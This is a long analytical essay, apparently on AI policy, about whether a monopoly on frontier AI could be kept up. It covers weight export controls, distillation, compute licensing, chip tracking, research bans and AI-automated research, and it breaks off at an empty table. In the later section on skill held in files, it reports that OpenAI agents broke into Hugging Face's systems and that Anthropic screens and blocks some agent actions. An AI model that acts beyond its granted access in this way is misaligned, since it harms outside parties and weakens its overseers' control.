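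The Trump administration never enforced these controls, and its chip rule of November 2026 removed them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Holland & Knight adds that the rule also removed a companion rule that extended the controls to some weights produced abroad. The government had stopped foreigners from querying a model for part of June, and five months later it repealed its only rule written specifically for weights, which are worth far more to a rival than the ability to query a model. The repeal probably changed little, because companies that sell access already guard their weights for commercial reasons and the government could still try to stop a particular transfer with another letter.

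Regulators cannot recall weights that a developer has published. Copying a model the size of GPT-3 takes 47 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the models remained easy to find.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but people who already had one could have kept using it. They could also have retrained it to answer requests it was meant to refuse. Anthropic's new classifier would not have helped, because it works only if whoever runs the model chooses to run the classifier too.

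Each open release therefore gives every challenger with enough chips a minimum level of capability. That capability loses value as the frontier advances, but a monopolist can't take it back, so the monopolist has to prevent the release, even when the developer is in another country.

China's open-weight models are the main obstacle to an American monopoly on frontier models. But Beijing may limit access too. If the final version of its draft export-control list treats publishing weights as an export, Chinese companies may need permission to release their best models. People in countries without a frontier laboratory would then depend more on whatever access American and Chinese companies chose to sell them.

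### Learning from a model's answers

A rival that can't get a frontier model's weights can still learn from its outputs through distillation. The rival puts a large number of questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers word by word.

In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model also learns from the probabilities behind each answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher model might give Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 7%. The student can learn from such figures that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Paris. A company that sells access can withhold the probabilities and return only text. The student then learns less from each answer, but can make up for that by training on more answers.

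DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1, showed how well a model can learn from another model's text alone. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error. DeepSeek owned R1, so it broke no one's terms of use, but training on a competitor's answers could work just as well.

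A company that sells a model's answers can't easily stop customers from training other models on them, because any answer useful to a customer is also useful as a training example. It can limit how much each customer can ask, watch for suspicious patterns, or refuse some customers altogether. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model in 2024. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to find the model's mistakes, and tighter limits drive some of those customers to competitors.

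### Accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, and in some cases through information from other companies. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts.

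The White House's science office made a similar accusation in April, describing industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China. The Chinese government rejected it as groundless. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used might have contained some. That is plausible, since people post AI-written text all over the web, but it doesn't explain the accounts opened in 2026 to question Claude, if Anthropic has identified their owners correctly.

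Even if all the accusations are true, the number of exchanges doesn't settle the dispute over whether distillation closes half the gap between Chinese and American models or much less. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, so it could have made a large difference. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the number in that experiment. It might still have helped with one narrow skill, but it could hardly explain the company's general progress.

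In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, a bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models in this way, and would let it impose sanctions on them. The bill lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In the White House document from the same month, the administration promised to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable but imposed no penalties. Sanctions might deter a company that wants American customers or investors, but they would have less effect on one that already can't buy American chips or open an account with an American laboratory.

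### Security and entrenchment

The security case for restricting access is strongest for hacking. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. If defenders get the model a few months earlier, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them. Even a short restriction can help, which makes it easier to justify than a permanent monopoly.

However, someone has to decide who counts as a defender. The organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June were American, and those that operate and defend critical infrastructure came first. A hospital in Brazil had to wait, even though it runs much of the same software. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who thought the Amazon team had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask, and called the government's response an own goal.

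Restricted access also favours companies that are already large. Anthropic is drafting a standard for judging how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each technique on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily an attacker could put it to use
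- how easily people could discover it

This seems sensible, and on Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point. But if governments adopt the standard, newcomers will have to meet rules written by the companies they want to compete with. They may also have to provide staff and computing power for official tests, which is far easier for Anthropic than for a start-up. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that such oversight could result in only a few models passing.

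Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. It warned that applying the 12 June standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticized the policy as ad hoc and transactional, CyberScoop reports.

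Without such a process, a government can use access as leverage over the developer. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not provide a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court when the June order arrived. The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but a company that knows officials can shut off its main product in an afternoon has a strong reason to give in next time.

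Cutting off foreign customers could also weaken the monopoly it is meant to protect, because those customers would again have a reason to build their own models. After June, foreign governments and companies knew that they could lose access within hours because of a letter they had no right to see or appeal. Most of them can't build a frontier model, but they can switch to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they have a copy.

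## Restricting computers and banning independent AI development

A government can't take back an AI model that people have already downloaded, but it could try to control the computers they use to run it or to train a better one. This is difficult because the same chips can train a language model, forecast the weather or render a video game.

No filter can reliably recognize every forbidden program. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. He also proved that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish. Henry Rice later extended this result to almost any question about what a program does. A censor can still block known programs, but users can rewrite a blocked program to look different but do the same thing.

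Training a frontier AI model is easier to restrict than printing a forbidden pamphlet, because it requires tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town, rather than a single copier. Most proposals for controlling AI would therefore restrict large collections of chips but not ordinary computers.

### Copiers, encryption and copy protection

Soviet offices kept photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who used them. Dissidents got around this with typewriters and carbon paper, making a few copies of a banned work at a time and passing them to readers who typed more. Romania went further in 1983 by requiring typewriter owners to get police permission and hand in a sample of the machine's type, so that the police could trace anonymous texts. Far less banned writing circulated in Romania than in the Soviet Union. But the Romanian secret police were also unusually thorough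 in other ways, so it is hard to say how much the typewriter rules contributed.

In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two agencies would each keep half of the key so that the police could decrypt the calls. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that a random fake would pass once in 65,536 tries. A computer could find one in under an hour, and the police could not then decrypt the call. The scheme was also voluntary. Other encryption was legal and often free, so hardly anyone wanted a chip that let the government listen, and the plan soon failed.

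In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the copy protection on films and music or to distribute tools for doing so. A year later a Norwegian teenager and others released a program that unlocked DVDs. An American court ordered a magazine to remove the program from its website, but by then people were printing the code on T-shirts. The law did keep large American companies from selling DVD copiers, because courts can find them and they have assets to lose. The same could be true of AI developers, because so far only large organizations can train frontier models.

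The writer Cory Doctorow expected many more such fights. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, Doctorow (2011) argued that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest substitute is a computer with hidden software that overrules its owner. According to an abstract of the talk in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, this would lead to "ubiquitous malware". Doctorow admits, in a passage quoted by Hertling, that some programs will frighten even him.

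His argument is strongest against controls on home computers, because those controls would require such software on every machine. It is weaker against controls on frontier training, because an inspector can find a huge data centre without inspecting personal computers. But this distinction holds only as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre.

### Licences above a compute threshold

Some proposals would require a licence for any training run above a certain number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, to progress towards AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Its draft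 treaty sets these limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

GPT-3 would have needed approval under these rules. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, would have been illegal, since training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Existing laws are much milder. The European Union's AI law, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses special risks, but it only imposes extra duties on the developer.

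MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The number of computing operations used in training is easier to measure. A licensing system with a threshold based on that number still needs a way to learn about training runs before they start, and must keep lowering the threshold as algorithms become more efficient.

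Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,500 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, five years later the same capability takes 32,500 / 3⁵, or about 130 H100s. The table also shows a slower rate and a much faster one, which comes from the low end of the estimates based on test scores.

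| | Efficiency doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Rises 16-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed now | 32,500 | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| After 1 year | 16,300 | 10,800 | 2,000 |
| After 3 years | 4,100 | 1,200 | 8 |
| After 5 years | 1,000 | 130 | Less than 1 |
| Time until 16 H100s are enough | 11 years | 7 years | Under 3 years |

This calculation assumes that a small developer learns every new method and that the methods save as much in small training runs as in large ones. If large runs benefit more, as some research suggests, the numbers will fall more slowly. The 16-fold rate is probably too high and is unlikely to last five years. But a developer who trained for a year instead of 90 days would need only a quarter as many chips.

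At the middle rate, in a little over four years, training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴. The model would then fall below MIRI's ban, though the developer would still need the inspectors' approval. Miotti and Wasil, who present another draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), want governments to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *Taking control* (2023) assigns that review to an international body. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical agency could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

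Each reduction brings more people under the rules. Many universities and medium-sized companies can afford 130 H100s. Scher and colleagues warn that if efficiency keeps tripling, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor so many computers and think it would be wrong to try. Doctorow feared this kind of monitoring.

### Registering data centres and checking customers

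Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, into declared sites. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

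Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a slightly smaller, unregistered cluster could therefore break the rules, but only slowly.

MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s from their buildings and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. Police could also use sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for informers. But smugglers have already moved an unknown number of chips, so any register of chips would start with large gaps.

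Registration also doesn't show who is using the chips. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power relies on data centres to check their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check whether a customer has Chinese or other restricted owners. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier needs a licence if somebody else rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company.

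The rule counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese company can't legally stay under the limit by splitting one large training run between them. It could still try to evade the limit through a shell company registered in someone else's name.

Identity checks would be less useful against domestic challengers, whose nationality wouldn't distinguish them from other customers. A cloud company would have to look for signs of forbidden training, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks. Some scientific simulations look similar from outside, so the company might also have to inspect its customers' programs.

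### Chips that report their location

Advanced chips can prove their identity with a secret key. In one method of checking their location, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a chip were supposed to be near a server in southern Malaysia but was actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

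Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates that the software update would cost less than a million dollars and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, very little compared with the value of the chips.

The method has limits. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer from a small device in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. He could also disconnect the chip. The authorities would notice the missing replies but wouldn't know where the chip had gone. The method also won't cover chips already abroad unless their owners install the update.

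The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia's trade association opposed it in March 2026, calling such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's engineers and other representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Chip companies also worry that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei.

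The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that March, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of timed signals, and that a company can prepare if it knows when the auditors are coming. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

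Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The measure was not yet law, but Nvidia had already announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its chip-tracking software. This makes the doubts of Nvidia's trade association harder to believe.

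### Chips that limit their own use

Chips could also be designed to prevent certain uses, for example by slowing the connections between them. Chips constantly exchange corrections to a model's weights during training, but they exchange much less when running a finished model. Slow connections would therefore make it hard to train large new models while still allowing people to use existing ones. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this control, so MIRI's draft bans research into them.

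Under another design, each chip would stop working unless it received a new digital permit every few weeks. Whoever issued the permits could shut down a challenger's computers without sending police to find them. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China jointly disable chips remotely if inspectors couldn't confirm that the chips' owners were obeying the rules. Nvidia says its chips have no such "kill switches" and opposes adding them.

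These controls have to withstand an owner who can take the chip apart. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop controls that would hold up against capable governments that feared getting caught. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might then take about four years, or modifying them might take one to two. Until then, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors inside the data centres.

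Nvidia tried a much simpler limit in 2021. Its RTX 3060 graphics card ran at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that switched off the limit, and in 2022 a mining company released a program that got around it on most affected cards. A government would probably take more care than Nvidia, which was only trying to save cards for gamers, but the government's opponents would also have stronger reasons to break the controls.

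### Banning research

Chip controls alone can't stop algorithms from improving, so MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain legal.

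The first difficulty is deciding what to forbid, since a mathematician working on medical images might find a faster way to train any model. Under MIRI's draft, a special office would settle such cases and receive reports of accidental discoveries.

The second is watching the researchers. Governments would interview them, track their jobs and put auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI and that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A government could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. MIRI's researchers admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

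The closest American precedent is the 1946 law that made data about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1979 the government used that law's successor to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Readers still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, but someone who reads about a better AI training method may already own enough chips to use it.

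A research ban could still slow progress a great deal, because most scientists want legal jobs and learn from each other's papers. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the developer in the example would need about 1,000 H100s after five years instead of 130. Inspectors would be much more likely to find a cluster of that size.

### Who would be exempt

Advocates of a ban fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which they consider far too high to accept. If the danger is real, one country can't remove it by stopping its own AI development, because others would catch up and continue.

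Critics argue that a ban gives a monopoly to anyone exempt from it. MIRI's draft agreement would bind both the United States and China, so neither could legally race ahead. MIRI's researchers admit that an authoritarian government could misuse the agreement's lists of chips and researchers, but they think an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

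A universal halt would still leave some companies and countries with an advantage. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. Companies could keep running those models, but newcomers couldn't train their own to match them. The United States and China could each veto the technical agency's decisions, and their inspectors would have to approve other countries' larger training runs. If the two governments later exempted themselves, they would already have the means to stop everyone else.

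Other advocates would deliberately exempt one developer. In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among its member countries. That would end the race between companies and might give researchers time to work carefully. But the members would have to keep any one country from taking over the body. A country that did so would control the best AI in the world, and its rivals would already have given up their own projects.

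Some investors believe the American government once planned to give a few companies a monopoly on AI. In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told him in May 2024 not to fund AI start-ups. He said they expected AI to belong to "two or three big companies working closely with the government" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He also said they had compared this with the secrecy around nuclear physics during the Cold War and threatened to impose similar secrecy on the mathematics behind AI.

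Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in opposing such a plan. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) notes that it isn't known which officials he met or how they remember the conversation. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the few favoured, said he had never heard of such a plan in his meetings with the administration. Some start-ups suspect OpenAI of wanting rules that would keep them out. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Altman says he wants regulation only for new and untested work at the frontier.

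Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, had given a milder account in July 2024, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes. He said officials believed that only a few companies would be able to build large models. The officials may have been predicting this because frontier training is extremely expensive, and Andreessen may have mistaken their prediction for a plan. The administration's published policy also suggests that it did not intend a ban. That same month, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being, although it wanted the government to keep watching for risks that might justify restrictions later.

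## Whether AI-run research closes the ways knowledge used to escape

A government that banned AI research would have to keep track of thousands of people, because much of the knowledge is in their heads. If AI systems did the research, a monopolist would have far fewer people to track, because hardly anyone would understand the newest methods well enough to take them to a rival. Nobody would need to publish those methods either. Staff who objected to the monopoly would also lose their leverage, because the work could go on without them.

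80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The leaders of a project that size have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but they don't have to convince an AI workforce. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to a leader's inner circle. Rulers and company heads have always depended on generals, officials or executives who could turn against them, and loyal AI systems might replace those people too.

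### People

Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the figure on its own workplace messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

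OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization got 3.1 workdays of labour from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, apparently because researchers now ask agents instead. Tacit knowledge normally spreads through such conversations, so researchers who leave for a rival may eventually take less of it with them.

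People still supply most of the judgment in research, and that judgment is probably what a rival would most like to hire. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A second run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work.

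The number of people who might leave with valuable knowledge was also growing until recently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

A company would have to reduce its staff drastically before this channel closed. Suppose each person who understands the key methods has a 2% chance of leaving for a rival in any year. With 100 such people, there is an 87% chance that at least one goes within a year. With ten, the chance is 18% in one year but 87% over ten years. (These numbers are invented. A company can also pay and watch ten people more closely than 100, which might lower the chance for each.)

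Employees still have some influence. In July 2026 about 1,337 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the signatories included chief scientists and company founders. Because senior people signed, the letter is weak evidence of how a company would treat objections from its junior staff.

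In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that his departure increased public anxiety about AI. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. We can't tell how much he influenced them. But a resignation can alarm the public even if the company no longer needs the person who resigned, so automation weakens this kind of influence less than it weakens a threat to stop work.

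### Models that outsiders never see

Researchers publish partly to build their careers, and laboratories let them publish partly because it helps with hiring. AI agents have no careers, so a company that relied on them would have less reason to publish. It could also keep its best model for internal research, so rivals could not distill the model by training their own on its answers.

AI companies already use their models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7. If AI-run research tripled the rate of progress, scores would rise by almost five points in six weeks. The gap between internal and public models could therefore grow even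 if companies released models as promptly as they do now.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Companies also have a reason to hide what they know about automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

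A company would lose revenue by withholding its best model. But AI laboratories get much of their money from investors, so a laboratory with patient investors or government backing could withhold a model for longer than its sales alone would allow.

### Skill that fits in a file

AI-run research could make theft much more rewarding. The Soviet Union and Pakistan still needed their own engineers to build anything from stolen nuclear designs. A thief who took the weights of an AI system that could do research would get the expertise as well as the plans, and could run as many copies of the system as the available chips allowed.

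Agents can also leave much fuller records than people do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If Anthropic keeps such records, it has a written account of what its agents tried and what failed. Human researchers often don't write down their failures, though knowing about them could save a newcomer a lot of time.

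A company can guard files more closely than people. It can keep weights on isolated computers and limit how fast data leaves the building, but it can't erase an engineer's memory. AI-run research might therefore make leaks rarer but much larger.

Agents might also carry information out themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. This was not a leak of OpenAI's methods, but an agent that can reach outside computers could also copy files to them.

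Anthropic screens every action its research agents take on the platform before they carry it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. These figures don't show how many harmful actions got through, or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

Tighter security can also slow a company's own research. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems because of evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. The following week, OpenAI used 59% less computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models. But researchers used more computing power for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

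### Rivals with AI researchers of their own

AI may also make independent rediscovery faster. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents that couldn't see the original papers proposed research directions much like those in the papers, but failed to pursue them properly. If later models can do so, a rival could work through a field's more obvious ideas without stealing anything or hiring anyone. The rival might not need its own frontier model, since the agents ran on a model that Anthropic sells.

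Testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. According to one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A rival would also need chips to run its AI researchers. In the past, a country short of chips could partly make up for it with talented people. If AI systems replace those people, denying a rival chips would also leave it short of researchers.

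This may matter more for a monopoly than any effect on secrecy, because chips are easier to withhold than people or ideas. But it gives a monopolist no advantage over a rival that already has plenty of chips, such as another large American company.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Some people expect AI-run research to widen a lead as well as protect it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view part of the "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that once AI does most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. The paper quotes an Anthropic investor pitch predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It is too early to judge that prediction, though Chinese laboratories were only about half a year behind for most of 2026.

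Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. But improvements also get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. The economists measure each of these effects by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

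a + b × c > 1,

where

- a is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, with AI's help held constant
- b is the effect of AI capability on that rate
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

If the total is less than 1, progress slows unless somebody adds people or chips. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, and no feedback through AI makes up the difference.

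The paper roughly estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort in AI have both been tripling each year. This suggests that research effort must triple every time efficiency triples to keep progress steady. Tripling efficiency also adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI to supply all the extra effort, each point would have to make research roughly 15% more productive. The economists estimate the gain at about 9% per point, so 7 points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of the required 3.

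Even 9% is probably too high. It assumes that Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they estimated, while models improved by 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point. But the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

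Such an acceleration would not necessarily lengthen a rival's lag. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and staff, learn nothing from each other, and one is six months ahead. The follower reaches every stage six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes, although the gap in capability widens as progress accelerates. For the lag to grow, the leader must gain another advantage, such as more chips bought with the revenue from better products, or use its AI to hold the rival back.

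An acceleration might also be brief, because the parts of the work that AI can't improve limit overall progress. If two steps in training a model each cost 1 unit and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, their total cost falls only by about half, from 2 units to 1.01.

The economists think progress is most likely to accelerate first in fields where a computer can easily check the results, such as mathematics and software. A leader might then pull ahead in those fields without gaining much elsewhere. That could still be dangerous, because computers can also easily check the results of many kinds of hacking.

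### Channels kept open on purpose

If fewer secrets escape by accident, outsiders will depend more on people whom the company or the law allows to report on what happens inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October 2026 the company began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its employees. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

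In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though it accepted that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could say whether the removals affected its findings.

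Evaluators can report what a company's AI can do without revealing how it works. Their reports help governments and voters decide whether to act, but give a challenger little to build with except the knowledge that something is possible. Anthropic gives evaluators access voluntarily, and a company determined to keep a monopoly could refuse. OpenAI thinks companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, which would leave them less choice about what they disclose.

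Whistleblowers can act without the company's permission, but they need protection from retaliation. Until 2024, OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticize it. The company dropped the policy after journalists exposed it. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier AI developers from punishing employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents.

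Automation also reduces how much employees see. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes only about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If an executive ordered agents to do something improper, no employee might be in a position to notice. Evaluators would then need access to the agents' records, and a law would have to stop the company from deleting those records.

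## Whether a technology monopoly could be kept up indefinitely

Even a monopolist whose methods rarely leak runs some risk each year that a challenger will break out. If this risk is a constant h per year, the monopoly survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t. At 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.01%.

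| Yearly chance of breakout | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Even odds of failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
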